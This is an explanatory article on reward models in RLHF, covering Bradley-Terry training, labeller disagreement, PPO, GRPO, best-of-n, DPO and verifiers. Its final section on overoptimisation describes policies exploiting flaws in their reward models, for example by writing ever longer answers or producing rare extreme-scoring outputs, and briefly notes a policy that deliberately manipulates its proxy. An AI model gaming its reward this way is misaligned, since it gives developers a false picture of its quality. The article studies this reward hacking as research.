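# Reward models as proxies for human judgement: scoring outcomes, scoring steps, and the effect of model size

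## What is a reward model, and what does it stand in for?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train it to predict how a person would judge the response, with higher numbers for answers people prefer and lower numbers for answers they reject. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because they can treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. People have mostly finished judging responses before the policy starts training, and the score then stands in for their judgement.

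### Why people do not do the scoring themselves

The arrangement is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as doing a backflip. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so paying a person to reward every movement would have cost far too much. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Each choice took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and a network fitted to their choices scored the rest.

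Scoring every response by hand is even less practical for language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses. A reader who spent one minute on each would need about 89,000 hours, more than forty working years. DeepSeek used automatic checks for that run, but any other scorer would have had to score just as many responses. Existing human scores would not help much either, because the policy changes as it trains and produces responses that nobody has rated. Something therefore has to extend the ratings to new text.

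Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of absolute scores because comparisons were easier to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. Someone who cannot decide whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7 can often tell which of two answers is better.

### From language model to scorer

A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Its last layer, the unembedding layer, converts that list into one score for each token (word piece) in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what comes next. To build a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that has a single output, usually called a scalar head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common version, which uses the hidden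 state at the last token, where the network has processed the whole response. Developers keep the rest of the language model, so the reward model starts with what the language model had learned about text.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that still uses this design, with a linear layer on top of a 72-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its developers trained it on human preference pairs for one pass through the data, and longer training gave worse results.

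What remains is to turn "A is better than B" into a training signal for a network that scores one response at a time. The standard bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

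Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

| Score gap (preferred minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
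| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is close to zero for a pair that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and that pair barely changes the weights. When the network ranks a pair the wrong way round, the loss grows with the gap between the two scores, and training on the pair moves them towards the correct order.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to every score turns a pair at 4 and 3 into 104 and 103, but the gap, probability and loss stay the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the loss gives no basis for comparing a 3 on one question with a 2 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends judging a reward model by its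 accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value. Multiplying the scores, unlike adding a constant, does change the predictions. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted chance from 0.73 to 0.88.

The formula also underestimates human error when the gap is large. Its predicted chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but real labellers misclick and lose concentration at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of a "right" choice at 95%.

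### The people behind InstructGPT's scores

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in unusual detail where such scores come from. To turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions, they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. Ranking is efficient because K responses yield K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36.

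The longer edition of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the extra pairs overlap heavily, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses. The training set held 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from OpenAI's customers and 6,623 from the labellers. The reward model later scored 256,000 responses during policy training.

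Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of the particular labellers who supplied its training data. They split the labellers into five groups, trained models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was left out once. The models predicted the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out, compared with 50% for random guessing.

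The drop of about three points suggests that the model had mostly learned preferences these contractors shared. The test is less informative about people in general, because the left-out labellers came from the same screened team. A separate group of contractors who weren't screened preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original team. This is some evidence that the preferences extend beyond that team, but only a little, because the same agencies supplied both groups.

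The reward model predicted labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (72.6%). The best possible predictor would always pick the response that most labellers prefer. By a rough calculation, it would be right about 84% of the time if labellers disagreed equally often on every pair, and about 73% of the time if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. So the reward model may have been close to the limit or about eleven points below it. In either case, much of its error came from disagreement among the labellers.

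### Where the score and the judgement come apart

A single score represents disagreement among labellers poorly. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The Bradley–Terry fit gives A a lead of 0.41, and a policy that seeks the higher score will produce A every time. If two equal camps hold strong and opposite views, the fitted gap is zero, the same as for a pair that nobody cares about. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on earlier work on annotation to argue that such splits often reflect ambiguity or real differences in values, so pooling the labels determines whose interpretation is kept. Pooling can also make reward models rely on spurious cues such as text format, as happened when pairs with opposite preferences were mixed in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were labelled by only one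 contractor each to save money, so the data usually didn't record disagreement over a given pair.

The labellers are also different people from the users. InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and had to guess what those people wanted. Of the 19 who answered a survey reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The researchers' own preferences also shaped the labels, because they told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and to reverse that order in the final evaluations. They also asked labellers to reward epistemic humility, which they suspect is part of the reason InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific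 group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

The judgements themselves may also be unreliable. A hurried labeller may miss an error and, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether some labels record a preference at all. They cite decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave close to random replies. In their own analysis of two feedback datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some nearly tied prompts would flip whichever raters one removed, so not all of these changes reflect errors in the original labels. Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that people probably hold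 stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Their worry applies mainly to contested questions of value, where I think it is hard to dismiss.

Even perfect labels would leave a last gap, because the reward model has to generalise from them. A label records which response won but not why. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a network can fit many of the labels by rewarding length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry models in general tend to pick up surface correlations with the label and miss qualities that take reasoning to see. More data or a better network can narrow this gap, but neither will make the labellers representative or catch an error that all of them overlooked. A reward model that predicted its labellers perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

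### Written verdicts and automatic checks

Developers also use scorers without a scalar head. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, sometimes after written reasoning. In the simplest case, which Lambert describes, a developer gives an existing model instructions for judging, a question and two answers, and asks which answer is better. The model stands in for human judgement, often indirectly. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generative reward model trained to match the median marks that several frontier models gave on each criterion of a rubric. A rule-based verifier is an ordinary program that stands in for a checkable fact. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the typical cases, in which the program compares a final answer in a fixed format with the known solution or runs submitted code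 against tests. People still have to choose what to check and, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, how much reward each property of a response should earn.

The boundary is less clear in practice. DeepSeek-V3's developers used a learned model to decide whether a free-form answer matched the known one, so the model stood in for a factual check. A scalar head also doesn't guarantee that people supplied the preferences. The helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* had a scalar head and was trained on 66,000 preference pairs, but another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences. It judged each pair four times with the order of the responses randomised, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also kept preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths across the dataset, so that the reward model would be less likely to reward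 length instead of quality.

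## How is a reward model used to train a language model?

Developers train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The starting policy is usually a language model already fine-tuned on example answers. They add the penalty because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and a policy that drifts far enough from them can produce bad text that still scores highly.

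### The objective and its exact solution

For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over responses y generated by π, and π₀ is the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and it equals the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The number β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset each nat of divergence.

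*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the solution as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula is much older than language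 models and is known in physics as the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

If a prompt has only two possible responses, which start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the formula multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(1/β).

| β | Probability of the better response | KL from the starting policy (nats) |
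|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | over 0.9999 | 0.69 |

At β = 0.5, the best policy still gives the worse response 12% of the time. Never giving that response would raise the average reward by 0.12, but it would also raise the penalty by 0.18.

The optimal policy depends on the starting policy as well as the scores. If a response starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 1 while everything else scores 0, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives it a probability of about 2%. A response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, but this doesn't affect the optimum, because Z cancels any constant added to every score for a prompt. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect as halving β, so the effect of a given β depends on how widely the reward model spreads its scores.

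Common values of β are small. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reproduction of the Reddit experiments, used 0.05. At that value, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds at the optimum by exp(20), about 485 million. A finite run of updates may not come close to that optimum, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that commonly used algorithms optimise approximations of the objective.

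### One PPO update, step by step

Z is a sum over every possible response, so no one can compute it for a real language model. Training instead improves the policy in small steps, using responses the policy has just generated. For InstructGPT and the Reddit summaries, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017.

In each update, the policy first generates responses to a batch of prompts (512 in InstructGPT). The reward model then gives each finished response a single score. It was trained to score only at the token that ends a response, so its output for an unfinished response is undefined. The reproduction of the Reddit work therefore gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end token, which also discouraged rambling.

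The training code then applies the KL penalty to each token. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the starting policy gave it 0.3. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the starting policy did, the token gets a small bonus instead. Over many samples, the penalties and bonuses average out to β times the KL divergence. Each token ends up with its own reward, and almost all of these rewards are tiny. In one summary logged in *The N+ Implementation Details*, the last token gets the reward model's score of 4.50 and the others get only their penalties.

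The fourth step turns these rewards into advantages. A token's advantage estimates how much better things went after the token than expected before it. The expectation comes from the value function, a second network that predicts the finished response's reward from the unfinished response. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the value function predicts 2.0 before a token and 2.6 after it, and the token's penalty is 0.03, the token gets credit for 2.6 − 2.0 − 0.03 = 0.57.

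The policy then changes, within limits. For each token the algorithm computes the ratio f between the token's new probability and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. With A for the advantage, it raises

min( f × A, clip(f, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where the clip function holds f between 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10 gains nothing further once it passes 0.12. A token with a negative advantage stops being pushed down at 0.08. When an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the full correction in place.

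Clipping restrains how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty discourages this by comparing the policy with the starting policy throughout training. After the policy update, the training algorithm also adjusts the value function towards the rewards received, then discards the batch and samples a new one. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses over 500 such rounds.

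OpenAI's first training runs made the model worse on public tests such as reading comprehension and translation, which the KL penalty evidently did not prevent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the remedy, which was to keep training on ordinary pretraining text alongside the reward, with eight times as many text examples as scored responses.

### Where the value function comes from

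PPO in this form needs the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reward model and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues made all four the same size and used about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning to train a 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

They tested whether the policy and the value function could share one network, which earlier work had done and which would save memory. Separate networks reached clearly higher reward, as measured by the reward model's score and not by human judgement. They attribute this to the value function's errors, which are largest early in training and can damage the policy when the two share a network.

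A separate value network also needs starting weights, and the reward model is a natural source. Both networks take a prompt and some response text and return a single number, and the reward model has already learned which features of an answer predict a high score. A value function that started without this knowledge would produce poor advantage estimates for the first policy updates. The ablation supports using separate networks more directly than it supports initializing the value function from the reward model. Other groups also use this initialization, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds a stage that trains the value function alone before policy training begins.

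Starting the value function from the reward model gives it only a partial head start, because reward-model training corrects the score at the final token and leaves the scores at earlier tokens unconstrained. *The N+ Implementation Details* found those earlier scores almost always negative, whatever the response. The value function therefore still has to learn during PPO what an unfinished response is worth. A reward model that is hard to train also makes a poor starting point for the value function, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion.

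### One score for hundreds of tokens

The value function matters so much because of the credit assignment problem. A reward model may give a 300-token answer a low score because of one wrong figure in the second sentence. The score doesn't indicate where the error is, but training has to change the probabilities of individual tokens.

PPO's standard method adds up the surprises that follow a token, counting nearer ones more. Call the surprise at token t

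δₜ = rewardₜ + V(after t) − V(before t)

where V is the value function's prediction. The advantage of token t is then δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ and so on, with λ = 0.95 in the Reddit reproduction. If the value function were useless and always predicted zero, the final score would reach the first token of a 53-token summary with a weight of 0.95⁵², about 7%. For a 300-token answer the weight would be less than one in a million. A good value function solves this by moving the surprise to the right place, because its prediction drops when the wrong figure appears and the tokens there take the blame.

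An imperfect value function assigns some of the blame for a low score to tokens that did not cause it. Much of this error cancels over many responses, since a harmless phrase appears in good answers as well as bad ones, but the process is slow and noisy. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for addressing this by giving tokens their own rewards, which it derives from preference data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, object that people judge claims and sentences, so a preference over whole answers holds little information about single tokens, and splitting it that finely can amplify its noise. Their method divides the score among sentences first and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence. They report steadier training with competitive results, though the extra detail is inferred from the same single score. Rewarding the steps of a solution separately adds new information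 only if someone has judged the steps.

### GRPO replaces the value function with a group average

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without a value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score becomes the expectation. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

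Four responses with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then applies a clipped update much like PPO's, but the KL penalty is normally a separate term in the loss rather than part of the reward.

Dropping the value function saves considerable memory because, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes, it is usually as large as the policy. Lambert counts two copies of the language model in memory instead of three, excluding the reward model. Training without a value function requires more sampling, and DeepSeekMath drew 64 responses for each question.

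Subtracting the group mean suits preference-trained reward models because it removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, a constant that PPO's value function has to learn. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. Two responses scoring 2.00 and 2.01 get nearly the same advantages as two scoring 0 and 10, so a difference that may be noise in the reward model can change the policy as much as a real one. When every response in the group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *OR Else* (2026) describes the advantage estimate as dependent on the group's size and the diversity of its rewards.

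GRPO also does not assign credit within a response, since every token gets the same advantage. In the 300-token answer with one wrong figure, it penalises the correct sentences as much as the error. The original version also divided each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a long bad answer received a smaller penalty than each token in a short one. Later work identified this as a bias towards longer responses, and some implementations have dropped the division.

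The method still worked well for mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* reports that after training, the most common answer among several samples was correct more often, but the chance that at least one sample was correct did not improve. This suggests that training mostly raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce, much as one would expect from a formula that reweights the starting policy. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that their narrow set of questions and plain sampling contributed to this result, so it does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

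### Best-of-n changes no weights

A reward model can also improve answers without training the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward model score. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squeezing the scale has no effect.

Choosing among n samples amounts to using a different policy, and its distance from the original has a simple formula:

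KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ranking all possible responses by score gives each one a position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ordinary sampling makes every position equally likely, while best-of-n multiplies the likelihood of position u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of best-of-n from ordinary sampling is the average logarithm of that factor over the kept responses, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

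The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that no single response has much probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true KL. For the earlier prompt with two equally likely responses, best-of-4 returns the better one unless all four samples are the worse one, which means it succeeds 94% of the time. The true KL is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The formula should be much closer for long free-form answers, where almost every sample is unique.

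Best-of-n is a mild form of optimisation that takes a lot of computation, because the distance from the starting model grows with the logarithm of n. Moving ten nats would take about 60,000 samples for every answer. PPO does its extra computation once, during training, and can move much further. Two badly overoptimised runs in *The N+ Implementation Details* ended roughly 50 and 85 nats from their starting models, and matching even the first by best-of-n would take more than 10²² samples per answer. But Stiennon and colleagues found that at equal average reward, people rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about the same, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

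### Online DPO uses the scores only to rank

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the solution of the KL-regularised objective and reads it backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward equals β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. In the two-response example at β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 give back a reward gap of exactly 1. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs:

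loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

In its original, offline form, DPO needs no separate reward model. It trains on preference pairs from a fixed dataset, and the policy itself acts as the scorer. The policy may score less accurately than a dedicated reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details* trained both on the same preference data in the same order, and the DPO policy predicted held-out choices less accurately at all three model sizes tried.

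A fixed dataset also becomes less representative of the policy's responses as the policy changes. Online DPO therefore uses a reward model again to rank new responses. In the version tested in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest become the preferred and rejected pair. The pair doesn't include the size of the score difference, so a small difference counts as much as a large one. The ranking still depends on the choice of reward model. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a model that came first overall on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, but scored lower than the runner-up on factuality.

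Lanchantin and colleagues compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On open-ended instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the starting model's answers to the benchmark's reference answers 27% of the time, after adjusting for length. This rose to 53% after offline DPO, 75% after GRPO and 83% after online DPO. On a second benchmark with a different judge, GRPO scored 54 and online DPO 50, so neither method was clearly better. Using fresh responses made more difference than the choice between these two methods. The responses didn't have to come from the very latest policy, though. On maths problems, a version that refreshed its sampling model only once every 100 updates did as well as fully online training. DeepSeekMath also reports a benefit from fresh responses. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the current policy clearly beat fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting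 policy, mostly late in training.

### Dividing the work between reward models and verifiers

The reward can also come from a rule-based verifier that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, instead of from a model of human preference. The objective and the updates stay the same. Recent recipes use both, mostly with verifiers for tasks where a program can check the result and reward models for the rest.

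*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model for mathematics, trained on labels that came from checking final answers. By 2025, DeepSeek had replaced that model with automatic checks for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which removed one source of errors that the policy could exploit. DeepSeek-R1 kept a learned reward model for helpfulness.

Training with a verifier requires care in how answers are checked and which prompts are used. Lanchantin and colleagues used a checker that accepts different forms of the same number, such as 2/4 and 0.5. They removed proof questions, which answer matching can't grade, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess correctly without useful reasoning. They also skipped prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because these gave no pair of right and wrong answers to learn from. Roughly half of the maths prompts in each batch were skipped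 for this reason.

They then combined both kinds of reward in one run, with the verifier scoring maths problems and a reward model scoring everyday requests in the same batch. Binary and continuous scores could share a batch because online DPO only compares responses to the same prompt. The combined run had better average results across the two kinds of task than training on either reward alone. It also beat training on the reward model alone, even on open-ended requests. This was one experiment on one small model, with other language models as judges, but it suggests that training on checkable problems can help a policy with requests that no program can grade.

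## What happens when a model is optimised too far against its reward model?

Training a model against a reward model maximises the reward model's score, which researchers call the proxy reward. They call the judgement it should predict the gold reward. The two usually rise together at first, but if training goes on long enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. This stage is called overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

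OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that optimising against the reward model improved summaries of Reddit posts at first and then made them worse, as judged by people. The reward model eventually became anti-correlated with human preferences, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

### Noise alone does not make the gold reward fall

In the simplest case, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise. Suppose both are normally distributed around zero, with equal variance, and the noise has nothing to do with quality. A response with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of only 1, because half of its lead comes, on average, from lucky noise. In general,

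expected gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has three times the variance of the gold reward, a proxy score of 2 predicts a gold score of 0.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula behind this prediction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They call the effect regressional Goodhart, a term from Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy.

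The fraction in the formula is always positive. In the equal-variance case, a proxy score of 4 predicts a gold score of 2, and a proxy score of 6 predicts 3. Selecting harder on the proxy therefore still raises the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rises, so a fall in gold reward must have another cause.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the overoptimisation to extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between proxy and gold scores breaks down outside the range of the training data. For example, if the reward model has learned to reward length, the policy may write longer and longer answers until the extra length adds nothing or does harm. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones. The taxonomy also covers a policy that deliberately manipulates its proxy. Gao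 and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking the gold reward throughout a training run takes a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human labellers. This gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and held back 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling. They scored the results with the gold model but did not use it in the optimisation. They set the KL penalty to zero except when studying the penalty itself.

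In one example from the study, the policy had to answer a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Its first sample was a ramble about clams. Among 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100 samples, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, the proxy's top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the gold model clearly makes mistakes of its own, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

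To describe those curves, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's average gold reward set to zero, the gold reward R at distance d is

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α controls the initial gain and β controls how quickly the gain wears off. The researchers fit both numbers to the data, and the values differ between the two methods.

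The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks when log d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |
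| KL at that distance, compared with the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gain would fall to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. The reinforcement learning peak is far more sensitive to β. If α/β is 3, the peak is at about 55 nats, and reducing β by a tenth moves it to about 106. The same reduction moves the best-of-n peak by less than a quarter.

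The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). They are less confident in the reinforcement learning formula near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. A policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward but still add to the KL divergence, so KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

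### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. By the formulas above, a smaller β means a later and higher peak. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. The researchers interpret the fall in β as a gain in robustness because they attribute most of the β term to failures outside the training data. Every proxy learned from the same 90,000 comparisons, so more data cannot explain the difference.

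Training the reward model on more data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

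The larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. With only two policy sizes, this is thin evidence for a general rule.

### Stopping early, with or without a KL penalty

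Stopping training when the gold reward peaks would avoid over-optimisation, but the peak is hard to find because the proxy reward keeps rising past it. Finding it requires gold judgements collected during training, for example by having people compare outputs from several stages. The scaling laws could reduce that work by predicting the peak from early measurements, but fitting them also takes gold judgements.

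Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early, because it only made the policy settle at a smaller KL distance. At a given distance, the policy had a higher proxy reward with the penalty than without it, but the same gold reward, so the penalty had not steered it towards improvements that need less change. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

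In theory, the KL penalty can also fail altogether. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then very rarely produce a few responses with extremely high scores. Suppose it produces scores above a threshold t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, whatever the threshold. The table compares the KL divergence between the two policies when the starting policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and with probability e^(−t) (a light tail).

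| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can increase its proxy reward without limit while its KL divergence from the starting policy approaches zero. It does this by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. It still behaves like the starting policy nearly all the time, so its true quality hardly changes. When the errors are light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality indefinitely.

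They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out rarer exploits. A developer worried about heavy tails can cap the reward, but this also removes real differences between very good responses.

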